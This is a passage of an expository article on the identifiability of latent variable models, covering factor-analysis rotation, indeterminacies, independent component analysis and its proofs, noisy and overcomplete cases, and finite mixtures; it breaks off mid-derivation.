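# Identifiability of latent variable models: when observed data determine a hidden variable

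## What it means for a hidden variable to be identifiable

A latent variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data using variables that nobody measures. For example, an examiner sees which questions each pupil answered correctly and assumes that each pupil has an ability, a number that cannot be measured directly, and that pupils with higher ability are more likely to answer most questions correctly. Ability is the latent variable and the answers are the observed data. The function that maps latent variables to observed data is called the mixing function, and in the simplest models it is a matrix.

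A latent variable model is identifiable when only one setting of its hidden part could have produced the distribution of the data, apart from harmless changes such as a different unit of measurement. Fitting software returns numbers for the hidden part either way. For example, it will print an ability for every pupil whether or not the pupils' answers determine one. If several quite different settings could have produced the distribution, the printed numbers depend partly on an arbitrary choice among them, and so does any interpretation of the numbers.

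Counts of accidents per person often come close to a negative binomial distribution, which has more people with no accidents, and more with many, than there would be if everybody had the same risk. A mixture can produce this distribution, with each person having accidents at random at a personal rate that differs between people. The same distribution can also arise when everybody starts out alike and each accident raises the chance of another. The encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* recounts that researchers assumed only the first mechanism was possible and inferred a latent trait, "accident proneness". The counts alone are no evidence for the trait, because both mechanisms can produce them.

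### The definition

Write $\theta$ for everything the model leaves open, that is, the mixing function and the distribution of the latent variables. Each value of $\theta$ implies one probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the observed data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable when the map from $\theta$ to $P_\theta$ is injective (one-to-one):

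$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

If a coin has an unknown chance $\theta$ of landing heads, $\theta$ is identifiable because it equals the long-run share of heads. Identifiability in this sense depends on the model, not the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

Koopmans and Reiersol posed the question in general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950), noting that economists, psychologists and biometricians had all met the same difficulty and described it in different terms. They defined a structure as one particular distribution of the latent variables together with one particular relation between latent and observed variables, and a model as a set of structures. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed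 data. A model identifies one of its structures if it contains no other structure equivalent to that one. They also warned that researchers should take a model's assumptions from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps from a taste for simplicity, but not from the wish to make some interesting quantity identifiable. The warning still applies, since every proof of identifiability works by restricting the model.

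### A coin with a hidden number inside

Hyvärinen and colleagues show how little it takes for the property to fail. Suppose that a computer simulates the coin. It draws a number $z$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, prints "heads" if $z$ is above zero and "tails" otherwise, and keeps $z$ to itself. The latent variable is $z$ and the parameters are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Writing $z = \mu + \sigma e$, with $e$ a standard Gaussian variable of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives

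$$P(\text{heads}) = P(\mu + \sigma e > 0) = P\!\left(e > -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. Only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ enters. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of 500. The data fix the ratio exactly and are silent on its two parts.

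One could set $\sigma = 1$ and call $\mu$ identified. This does no harm as long as everyone remembers that it is a convention. The model can still produce every chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1, so no record of tosses could be evidence against it. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption observationally restrictive if it shrinks the set of distributions a model can generate, which means that data can in principle refute it. A claim of identifiability that depends on a restrictive assumption therefore depends on something that could be false, whereas setting $\sigma = 1$ only picks a unit.

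### Factors that rotate freely

Factor analysis is the case from which most of the later theory grew. Psychologists developed it for intelligence tests. A person takes a battery of tests, and the model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few common factors plus a part peculiar to that test. In symbols,

$$x = As + n,$$

where $x$ is the vector of scores, $s$ the vector of factors, $A$ the matrix of weights (the factor loadings) and $n$ the noise. The classical version takes the factors to be independent standard Gaussian variables.

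To see the failure in its barest form, drop the noise, take as many factors as tests, and let $A$ be an orthogonal matrix $U$, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Since $U^\top U = I$, the factors behind a given $x$ are $s = U^\top x$. The density of $x$ is then the Gaussian density at that point times $|\det U^\top|$, which accounts for any stretching of volume by the map:

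$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 \lVert U^\top x\rVert^2\right) \lvert\det U^\top\rvert = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 \lVert x\rVert^2\right).$$

The last step holds because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and has determinant 1 or −1. The result does not depend on $U$, so every rotation gives the same data distribution.

The same problem arises in the general case. With an arbitrary $A$ and Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma$, the scores are Gaussian with covariance $AA^\top + \Sigma$. Replacing $A$ with $AR$, for any orthogonal $R$, leaves this covariance unchanged because $ARR^\top A^\top = AA^\top$. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so the scores have the same distribution under $A$ and $AR$. Counting suggests the same thing more roughly, since ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances,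 while a ten-by-ten mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries.

Suppose one analyst's solution has a verbal and a numerical factor, and a pupil scores 1 on both. A second analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees and finds a factor for general ability, on which the pupil scores about 1.41, and a factor for leaning towards words or numbers, on which the pupil scores 0. Both solutions fit equally well on any amount of data, so analysts using this model cannot determine whether "general ability" is the real factor. The known remedy is to assume that the factors are independent and not Gaussian.

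Koopmans and Reiersol let the common factors correlate with one another, which allows more loading matrices to fit the same data. If $A$ is a possible matrix of loadings, then so is $A\Psi$ for any invertible matrix $\Psi$, provided that the covariance of the factors changes to match. The smallest number of factors compatible with the data is still identifiable in their model, and in general so are the variances specific to each test, if there are few enough factors relative to the number of tests.

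### Indeterminacies, and what survives them

Few interesting models are exactly identifiable. Useful results usually show that a model is identifiable up to an indeterminacy, which is a set of changes to the latent variables that the data can never rule out. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) explains in general where these changes come from, for models whose mixing functions are one-to-one and all have the same range. A change of the latent space belongs to the indeterminacy if and only if it equals one permitted mixing function followed by the inverse of another, and also transforms one permitted latent distribution into another.

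In factor analysis, the data determine the scale of the factors but not their rotation, because the latent distribution is fixed as a standard Gaussian, which changes under rescaling but not under rotation. In independent component analysis, the factors must be independent but can have any non-Gaussian distributions. Rescaling a factor gives another allowed distribution, so the data don't determine its scale. Rotations are generally ruled out because they make the factors dependent.

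How much an indeterminacy matters depends on how the latent variables will be used. People most often ask whether a single coordinate, such as coordinate 3, means something.

| Identifiable up to | What may differ between two equally good fits | What one may conclude about a single coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact) | Nothing | Its value, sign and unit are all meaningful |
| Reordering and rescaling | The coordinate's position in the list, its unit and its sign | It is the same quantity in every fit; ratios of its values hold, and so does its ranking of data points, apart from a possible reversal |
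| Reordering and a separate invertible nonlinear function of each coordinate | As above, and the spacing of its values | Still the same quantity; for continuous functions the ranking holds up to reversal, but ratios and differences do not |
| Rotation | The direction of every axis | Nothing; distances and angles between whole latent vectors hold |
| Any invertible linear map | Axes, lengths and angles | Nothing; a quantity that some weighted sum of coordinates recovers in one fit is recoverable by a weighted sum in every fit |
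| Any invertible map | Everything except which points coincide | Nothing; one knows only whether two data points have the same latent vector |

Reordering appears almost everywhere. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022), on models with several hidden yes-or-no variables, describes it as an "inevitable but trivial" issue, since the data don't determine which variable comes first. The rows do not always run from better to worse. Rotation preserves distances between points, while nonlinear rescaling of the coordinates changes them. A biologist who only wants to know which cells are similar may therefore prefer rotation, but someone who wants to name a coordinate needs one of the top three rows.

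Xi and Bloem-Reddy make this precise by defining an identifiable task as one that gives the same result for two laboratories with different but equivalent fits. For example, if each laboratory tests whether an observed variable is independent of a particular latent coordinate, they will agree even if their versions of the coordinate differ by a nonlinear invertible function, because applying such a function to a variable cannot create or remove independence. But if each laboratory takes a data point, adds one unit to a latent coordinate and generates the corresponding synthetic data point, their results will generally differ, because "one unit" means something different in each fit. Work on generative models often includes demonstrations of this second kind, and most models do not support them.

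Some quantities are identifiable even in the case described in the bottom row. Latent coordinates change between training runs, and so do the straight-line distances between them. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses differential geometry to prove that suitably defined distances and angles between latent points are still identifiable. This is possible because a mixing function traces out a surface in the space of the data, and a length along that surface is the same however one labels the points on it.

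### Identifiability is not estimation

Identifiability concerns what one could learn from knowing the distribution of the data exactly. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps, from the observations to their distribution and from the distribution to the underlying structure. Sample size matters only in the first step. A million tosses of the simulated coin determine the share of heads to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they do no more than ten tosses would to separate $\mu$ from $\sigma$.

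An identifiable model can still be practically impossible to estimate from the available data, since two parameter values may imply nearly identical distributions. For a fixed number of observed variables, identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for good estimation. A recent result on exam-type models shows that this claim needs qualification when the number of variables is large.

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study a model of answers to $p$ yes-or-no questions. A pupil with latent abilities $z$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability $f(\beta_j + \alpha_j^\top z)$, where $\beta_j$ sets how easy the question is, $\alpha_j$ sets how strongly each ability affects the answer, and $f$ is an S-shaped curve that the researcher chooses in advance. The model leaves the distribution of abilities in the population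 unspecified. After fixing the mean and covariance of the abilities and setting rotation aside, Cui and Xu prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. Every sufficiently small change in the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s has a matching change in the ability distribution that leaves the probabilities of all answer patterns unchanged. Identifiability still fails if the two ability distributions must share their mean, variance, skewness and any further finite list of moments. The result is plausible because $p$ questions have only $2^p$ answer patterns, and finitely many probabilities cannot determine a whole distribution curve.

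Yet the ambiguity is small. Under regularity conditions, two parameter settings that imply the same data differ by at most $C\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$, for some positive constants $C$ and $c$, and this bound shrinks faster than any power of $1/p$. The estimation errors can therefore go to zero as the numbers of pupils and questions both grow, although the parameters are never exactly identifiable for any finite exam. Cui and Xu call this asymptotic identifiability. It describes what happens as the exam grows, and because the constants are unspecified, it can't be used to determine whether forty questions are enough.

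### Parameters and latent values

The formal definition concerns parameters, but people usually care about the latent values, such as a pupil's ability rather than the loadings of the test. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that "identifiability of the latent variables" is a slight abuse of language. If there is no noise and there are at least as many observed variables as factors, we can recover $s$ by inverting $A$. With noise, even perfect knowledge of $A$ is not enough to recover $s$.

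Suppose a pupil's test score is $x = s + n$, where ability $s$ and noise $n$ are independent standard Gaussians and every parameter is known. A pupil who scores 2 may have high ability or may have been lucky. The score gives only a posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of different abilities given that score. Here it is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation of about 0.7. Giving the same pupil more tests would narrow this distribution, but testing more pupils would not. In noisy models, identifying the parameters therefore gives at most the correct posterior over the latent values, and only up to the model's indeterminacy.

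### Weaker forms of the property

A model is generically identifiable if identifiability holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a randomly drawn value has zero probability of hitting. *Blessing of Dependence* credits the concept to Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009). Generic identifiability is often enough in practice, but a scientific theory may predict one of the exceptional values, such as a loading of exactly zero.

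Parameters are partially identifiable when the data narrow them to a set of more than one value, or determine only some function of them, such as the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ for the simulated coin.

Near-identifiability is identifiability up to the indeterminacy plus a bounded error, usually written $\epsilon$.

### Same answer every time, or the right answer

Questions of identifiability now arise for neural networks too. A neural network computes its output in successive steps called layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into the next. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. Activations are hidden in an unusual sense, since anyone who has the network can read their exact values. The questions are whether a second network, trained from scratch on the same data, would compute the same activations, and whether activations correspond to anything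 in the process that generated the data.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give these two doubts separate definitions. Training looks for parameters that minimise a loss, a measure of error averaged over the data. Let $f_\theta$ be the representation, the function that takes an input to its activation in a network with parameters $\theta$. The representation is statistically identifiable if any two minimisers $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the expected loss satisfy

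$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for some $h$ in a stated group of transformations, such as the rotations or the invertible linear maps. With $\epsilon = 0$ this is identifiability up to the indeterminacy, and with $\epsilon > 0$ it is near-identifiability, the form in which Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem about the intermediate layers of networks. The norm takes the worst case over inputs, ignoring only inputs of probability zero. Structural identifiability replaces the second network by the latent variables $u$ that actually generated the data: for every minimiser there must be an $h$ in the group with $\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon$.

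Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how a model's parameters can be statistically identifiable even when the model is wrong. Nelson and colleagues use a regression of this kind as an example. Let $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares line is $y = x - \tfrac16$. Every analyst who fits a line to enough data will arrive at this one, so the slope and intercept are statistically identifiable, but the line is not the true relation between $x$ and $y$.

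Conversely, if two networks each match $u$ exactly after a transformation from the group, then undoing one transformation and applying the other takes the first network's representation to the second's. When the match is only approximate, Nelson and colleagues need the transformations to be bounded, because otherwise undoing one could magnify the error. So if retrained networks disagree by more than the indeterminacy allows, this counts against any claim that they have recovered the true factors, provided that training reached the minimum. Agreement is much weaker evidence in favour of such a claim, because networks with the same architecture and loss can share the same distortion.

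These terms are also used in other senses. Nelson and colleagues trace the structural notion to Koopmans and Reiersol, who assume that the model contains the true structure. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) uses the phrase for how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs reveal its internal couplings. Much of the literature on independent component analysis makes no distinction, because it assumes the model is true, in which case a unique solution is also the correct one.

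Xi and Bloem-Reddy remark that talk of recovering the true latent factors requires the philosophical position that the factors objectively exist and the premise that the model contains the distribution that generated the data. These are large assumptions to make about a pupil's ability, let alone about whatever produced a billion web pages. Statistical identifiability requires neither.

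## Independent sources mixed linearly

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear mixing of factor analysis but assumes that the hidden factors are independent and, with at most one exception, not Gaussian. These assumptions rule out the arbitrary rotations that factor analysis allows. In ICA the factors are called sources, because much of the early work tried to separate mixed signals, such as two voices picked up together by two microphones. Hyvarinen and Oja (2000) also describe using ICA to remove artifacts from brain recordings and to find hidden factors in financial time series. Engineers had working separation methods in the 1980s, but according to Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, there was at first no rigorous explanation of why they worked.

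The model is

$$x = As,$$

where $x$ holds $n$ observed variables, $s$ holds $n$ independent sources, none of them constant, and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. There is no noise. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, supplied the missing theorem. If at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of $x$ determines the columns of $A$ up to order and scale, and inverting $A$ then gives the sources up to order and scale. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state the result as an equivalence, since identifiability always fails with two or more Gaussian sources.

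The proof below fixes the variance of every source at 1, which leaves only the signs and the order open.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts with whitening, a linear transformation that makes the observed variables uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance matrix of $x$ is $C = AA^\top$. Choose a matrix $V$ with $VCV^\top = I$, for instance the inverse square root of $C$, and let $z = Vx$. Then $z = Qs$ with $Q = VA$, and

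$$QQ^\top = VAA^\top V^\top = VCV^\top = I,$$

so $Q$ is orthogonal. The analyst can compute $V$ from the data, so only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, remains unknown. With ten observed variables, this rotation accounts for the 45 unknowns that the variances and covariances leave open. In a thesis on ICA, Eriksson describes whitening as removing about half of the unknowns. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding uncorrelated directions in data, can do this step but gets no further, because it uses only covariances.

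Suppose two settings of the model fit the same whitened data, one with sources $s$ and the other with sources $s'$. Then $s'$ has the same distribution as $Ms$ for some orthogonal matrix $M$, so the entries of $Ms$ must be independent. The theorem follows if $M$ can only reorder the sources and change their signs.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which two statisticians proved independently in the 1950s, concerns two weighted sums of independent variables $u_1, \dots, u_n$, written $v_1 = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $v_2 = \sum_i b_i u_i$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, then every non-constant $u_i$ whose weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ are both non-zero is Gaussian.

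Pavan and Miranda outline why. The characteristic function of a variable $u$ is the average of $e^{itu}$ as a function of $t$, and it determines the distribution of $u$. Let $\psi_i$ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of $u_i$. Since both the $u_i$ and the two sums are independent, the logarithms add up:

$$\sum_i \psi_i(a_i t_1 + b_i t_2) = g_1(t_1) + g_2(t_2).$$

Each term on the left with $a_i b_i \neq 0$ depends on $t_1$ and $t_2$ jointly, but the right-hand side has no joint terms. A lemma shows that the equation can hold only if those $\psi_i$ are polynomials near zero, and another theorem shows that only Gaussian and constant variables have polynomial $\psi_i$. (Variables that enter both sums in the same proportion need a small extra argument.) For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_i^2$, $\psi_i$ is quadratic and contributes a joint term $-a_i b_i \sigma_i^2 t_1 t_2$. These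 joint terms cancel exactly when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are uncorrelated.

The last step of the proof applies the theorem to the rows of $M$. If a column of $M$ has two or more non-zero entries, the corresponding source appears in at least two of the independent outputs, so it is Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix cannot have exactly one such column. If every other column had a single non-zero entry, those entries would lie in different rows. The remaining column is perpendicular to all the others, so it would be zero in each of those rows and could have only one non-zero entry. So if one column has two or more non-zero entries, another does too, and at least two sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the premise. Each column of $M$ therefore has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

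Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof for sources with smooth densities $p_i$. If the entries of $Ms$ are independent, their log joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. Its matrix of second derivatives is $MDM^\top$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of $\log p_i$, so $MDM^\top$ is diagonal. For non-Gaussian sources the entries of $D$ vary from point to point, so at some point they all differ. There, $MDM^\top$ is a diagonal matrix with distinct entries, so its eigenvectors, the columns of $M$, are coordinate axes up to sign. For Gaussians with variance 1, $D$ is $-I$ everywhere, and $M$ can be any rotation.

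### An example with numbers

Take two independent sources spread evenly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives each a variance of 1. The excess kurtosis of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It equals 0 for a Gaussian. Here the average fourth power is 1.8, so the excess kurtosis is −1.2. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives the mixtures

$$y_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

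Both have variance 1 and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so covariances alone give no sign of any mixing.

Fourth-order statistics do. Excess kurtosis is a special case of a cumulant, a kind of statistic that adds up over independent variables. Multiplying a variable by $c$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $c^4$, so each mixture has a fourth cumulant of $\tfrac14(-1.2) + \tfrac14(-1.2) = -0.6$. There is also a cross-cumulant, which for two uncorrelated variables with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of $y_1^2 y_2^2$ minus 1. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ were independent, the average would be 1 and the cross-cumulant 0. In fact

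$$E[y_1^2 y_2^2] = \tfrac14 E\big[(s_1^2 - s_2^2)^2\big] = \tfrac14(1.8 - 2 + 1.8) = 0.4,$$

so the cross-cumulant is −0.6 and the mixtures are dependent. A drawing makes the dependence plain, because the rotation turns the square of possible source values into a diamond. When $y_1$ takes its largest value, $\sqrt6$, the point is at a corner of the diamond and $y_2$ must be 0.

Other angles give the following values.

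| Rotation away from the sources | Covariance | Excess kurtosis of each signal | Cross-cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 0 | −1.05 | −0.15 |
| 30° | 0 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| 45° | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 90° | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

At an angle $\theta$ the cross-cumulant is $-0.6\sin^2 2\theta$, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations swap the sources or flip their signs, as the theorem allows. The kurtosis column also suggests finding the sources by looking for the weighted sums furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues connect this with the central limit theorem, since sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

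With Gaussian sources, the same calculation gives a table of zeros. Uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent, so any rotation of the sources fits the data equally well, as in factor analysis.

Nonzero excess kurtosis is a convenient sign that a source is non-Gaussian, but some non-Gaussian distributions have an excess kurtosis of 0. A method that uses only fourth cumulants cannot separate two such sources, although the theorem guarantees that the data determine them.

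### Gaussian and nearly Gaussian sources

The proof shows that a non-Gaussian source can appear in only one output. If two of ten sources are Gaussian, the data therefore still determine the other eight but cannot separate the two Gaussian sources from each other.

Real sources are seldom exactly Gaussian, but estimating $A$ from sources that are close to Gaussian takes a lot of data, a requirement that exact identifiability theorems don't cover. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied sources whose distribution is a Gaussian mixed with a small amount of something else, and let this contamination shrink as the number of samples $n$ grew. Their results suggest that if it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ or faster, the data determine $A$ only up to the product $AA^\top$, which the covariances already give. Halving the contamination therefore requires roughly four times as much data.

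### Dependent sources

The theorem requires more than uncorrelated sources. Pavan and Miranda point out that sources may not be separable even if every pair of them is independent, because three variables can be independent in pairs without being independent together. If the sources are mutually independent, finding outputs that are independent in pairs is enough to separate them.

Different kinds of dependence cause different problems. Suppose the true hidden variables were the dependent pair $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the example. ICA would then return $s_1$ and $s_2$, which are independent and fit the data exactly, so no test on the data could show that they are the wrong pair.

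Suppose instead that the two hidden variables are the coordinates of a point spread evenly over a disc. They are uncorrelated, and rotating the disc changes nothing, so the data cannot determine the axes. But the independence assumption can still be tested against the data. A linear map turns the disc into an ellipse, while two independent variables that each range over an interval fill a rectangle, which a linear map turns into a parallelogram. The ICA model with two sources therefore cannot produce this distribution, which makes independence an observationally restrictive assumption in the sense of Koopmans and Reiersol. If the best outputs are still clearly dependent, that is evidence against the model, but independent outputs do not prove that the original sources were independent.

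A weaker assumption is that the sources fall into independent groups, with dependence allowed within each group. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the data determine the groups, provided that no group splits further into independent parts. The data still do not determine the axes within a group.

### Noise

With Gaussian noise $n$, the model becomes $x = As + n$ and the covariance of $x$ becomes $AA^\top + \Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. Whitening with this matrix does not in general reduce $A$ to a rotation, so the first step of the proof fails.

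The matrix $A$ is still identifiable if the sources are non-Gaussian. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero, so adding Gaussian noise does not change the fourth-order cumulants of the data. If we add noise with variance 0.5 to each mixture in the example, the variances rise to 1.5, but the cross-cumulant stays at −0.6.

Davies (2004), in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*, showed that the data determine the mixing but only partly determine the noise covariance. Suppose a source is the sum of a non-Gaussian part $w$ and an independent Gaussian part $g$. Moving $g$ from the source to the noise leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the data do not determine how much Gaussian variation belongs to the source.

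Because noise leaves the values of the sources uncertain, the analyst also has to decide what to optimise when estimating them. Weiss and Yeredor (2019), in *A Maximum Likelihood-Based Minimum Mean Square Error Separation and Estimation*, note that separating the sources as fully as possible often leaves a lot of noise in the result, while the estimates closest to the true sources often contain some of the other sources.

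### More sources than observations

When there are more sources than observed variables, a situation called overcomplete, $A$ has more columns than rows and no inverse. The data may still determine $A$, but they no longer determine the sources. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and an observation $x = (2, 3)$. Every source vector of the form $(2-t,\ 3-t,\ t)$ produces it. Knowing the distributions of the sources makes some values of $t$ more probable than others, but picking one value takes a further assumption, such as that most sources are zero at any one time. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, accordingly gave a separate theorem for each of the three properties in their title. Sometimes $A$ is all that anyone needs. Wang and Seigal mention causal inference, where the mixing matrix encodes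 which variables affect which.

If no source is Gaussian, $A$ is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are proportional, however many columns there are. Wang and Seigal settled the case where one source may be Gaussian. They showed that when no two columns $a_j$ of $A$ are proportional, $A$ is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no linear combination of the matrices $a_j a_j^\top$ equals $bb^\top$ for a vector $b$ that is not proportional to any $a_j$. The condition involves only second-order products because a Gaussian source contributes nothing to cumulants above second order. Those higher cumulants determine the columns of the non-Gaussian sources, and the covariance must then determine the remaining column.

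The matrix above fails the test, since $b = (1,2)$ satisfies $bb^\top = -a_1a_1^\top + 2a_2a_2^\top + 2a_3a_3^\top$. Wang and Seigal turn this into an explicit pair of models. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ have exponential distributions, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent. The observed data are

$$x_1 = s_1 + r_1 + r_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + 2r_2.$$

One reading has the sources $s_1 + r_1$, $s_2$ and $r_2$, with the Gaussian $r_2$ entering through the column $(1,2)$. Another has the sources $s_1$, $s_2 - r_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$, with the Gaussian $r_1 + r_2$ entering through the column $(1,1)$. The three sources are independent in both readings, in the second because $r_1 + r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$ are uncorrelated Gaussians.

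For a generic matrix $A$, one without special structure, identifiability usually depends only on the matrix's size. With $I$ observed variables and at most one Gaussian source, $A$ is identifiable if there are at most $I(I-1)/2$ sources, and never if there are more than $I(I-1)/2 + 1$. Ten observed variables therefore allow 45 sources. No known algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a particular matrix is identifiable.

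### Sources with different time correlations

The analysis so far treats the data points as an unordered collection. If $x(t)$ is a time series, the order of the data also provides information that can identify even Gaussian sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this approach to work by Tong and colleagues in 1991 and Belouchrani and colleagues in 1997.

Suppose that the sources are independent of one another at all times, and that each has an autocorrelation $\rho_i(\tau)$, the correlation between its value now and its value $\tau$ steps earlier. After whitening, $z(t) = Qs(t)$ as before, and the covariance between $z(t)$ and $z(t-\tau)$ is

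$$Q \,\mathrm{diag}\big(\rho_1(\tau), \dots, \rho_n(\tau)\big)\, Q^\top.$$

The analyst can estimate this matrix from the data. If the sources' autocorrelations at lag $\tau$ all differ, its eigenvectors are the columns of $Q$, up to order and sign. The argument uses only covariances, so it works whether or not the sources are Gaussian.

Suppose two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.1 at lag 1, and are mixed by a 45-degree rotation. At any one moment the mixtures are uncorrelated, but the covariance between one mixture now and the other one step earlier is $(0.9 - 0.1)/2 = 0.4$. Undoing the rotation makes this covariance zero, and no other angle does so except those that also swap the sources or flip their signs. If both autocorrelations were 0.5, the covariance would be zero at every angle, so lag 1 could not identify the rotation. Several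 lags can be used together, as long as each pair of sources has different autocorrelations at one or more of them. If two Gaussian sources have the same autocorrelation at every lag, the data cannot distinguish them from rotated mixtures of the two.

Changes in variance over time can serve the same purpose. If one source becomes louder in the second half of a recording and the other does not, the covariance matrices of the two halves together determine the rotation.

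Gaussian sources can sometimes also be separated when the signals are complex-valued, as is common in wireless communications. In *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, Eriksson and Koivunen extended the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to complex signals and pointed out that these signals have two covariance matrices, the usual one and a "pseudo-covariance" computed without taking complex conjugates. A single transformation can make both matrices diagonal, and it is essentially unique when the diagonal entries of the transformed pseudo-covariance all differ. The pseudo-covariance therefore has the same role here as the covariance at a time lag has for a time series.

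## Discrete hidden variables and conditionally independent observations

Many hidden variables take only a few values, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a pupil has learned to subtract fractions. In the models below, the observations are independent given the hidden value, whereas in ICA the hidden sources are independent of one another. For example, three test results from one patient are correlated across the population because sick patients tend to test positive on all three, but among sick patients the errors of the three tests may be unrelated.

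### Mixtures

Suppose a population consists of $r$ classes, where class $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and its observations follow the distribution $P_i$. If the classes are hidden, the observed data follow the mixture $\sum_i \pi_i P_i$. The numbering of the classes is arbitrary, so the shares and distributions can be identified at best up to relabelling.

Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable exactly when no finite set of distinct members of the family is linearly dependent. If $\sum_i a_i P_i = 0$ and some $a_i$ are not zero, then moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by the total weight, which is the same on both sides, gives two different mixtures with the same distribution. Conversely, if two different mixtures have the same distribution, subtracting one from the other gives a linear dependence.

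Distinct Gaussian densities are linearly independent, as Teicher showed in 1963. If a linear combination of them equals zero, consider the term with the largest variance (or, among several with that variance, the largest mean). Its density exceeds each of the others by a factor that grows without bound in the right tail. The other terms can't cancel it there, so its coefficient must be zero, and repeating the argument shows that the remaining coefficients are zero too.

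One flip per coin does not determine the mix of coins in a box. If half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, a toss of a randomly drawn coin gives heads half the time. The same is true of a box split evenly between 40% and 60% coins, and of a box of fair coins.

Recording several yes-or-no variables per person doesn't make the model strictly identifiable either. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, note that this follows from a theorem by Teicher about mixtures of independent coin flips. Yet researchers had used these mixtures for decades, for example to classify bacteria, and estimation seemed to work. Allman and colleagues explained this by showing that, with enough variables, the non-identifiable parameter values form a set of measure zero, so the models are generically identifiable.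 Their proof relies on a theorem about three-way arrays that Kruskal published in 1977.

### From conditional independence to a three-way array

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be three observed variables that are independent given the class. Write $p_{ij}(u)$ for the probability that $X_j = u$ in class $i$. Then

$$P(X_1=u, X_2=v, X_3=w) = \sum_{i=1}^r \pi_i\, p_{i1}(u)\, p_{i2}(v)\, p_{i3}(w).$$

These probabilities form a three-dimensional table, which is a sum of one product term per class. For each variable $X_j$, let $M_j$ be the matrix whose row $i$ is the distribution of $X_j$ in class $i$.

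With only two observed variables, the joint probability table is a matrix, $M_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(\pi) M_2$. A matrix has many factorisations, since one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors. Factors can rotate in factor analysis for the same reason, although here the entries must remain probabilities.

A third variable removes the freedom. Take the simplest case, in which $M_1$ and $M_2$ are square and invertible. Let $P_w$ be the slice of the table with $X_3 = w$, and let $P$ be the sum of all slices, which is the two-variable table. Then

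$$P_w P^{-1} = M_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(p_{13}(w), \dots, p_{r3}(w)\big)\, (M_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

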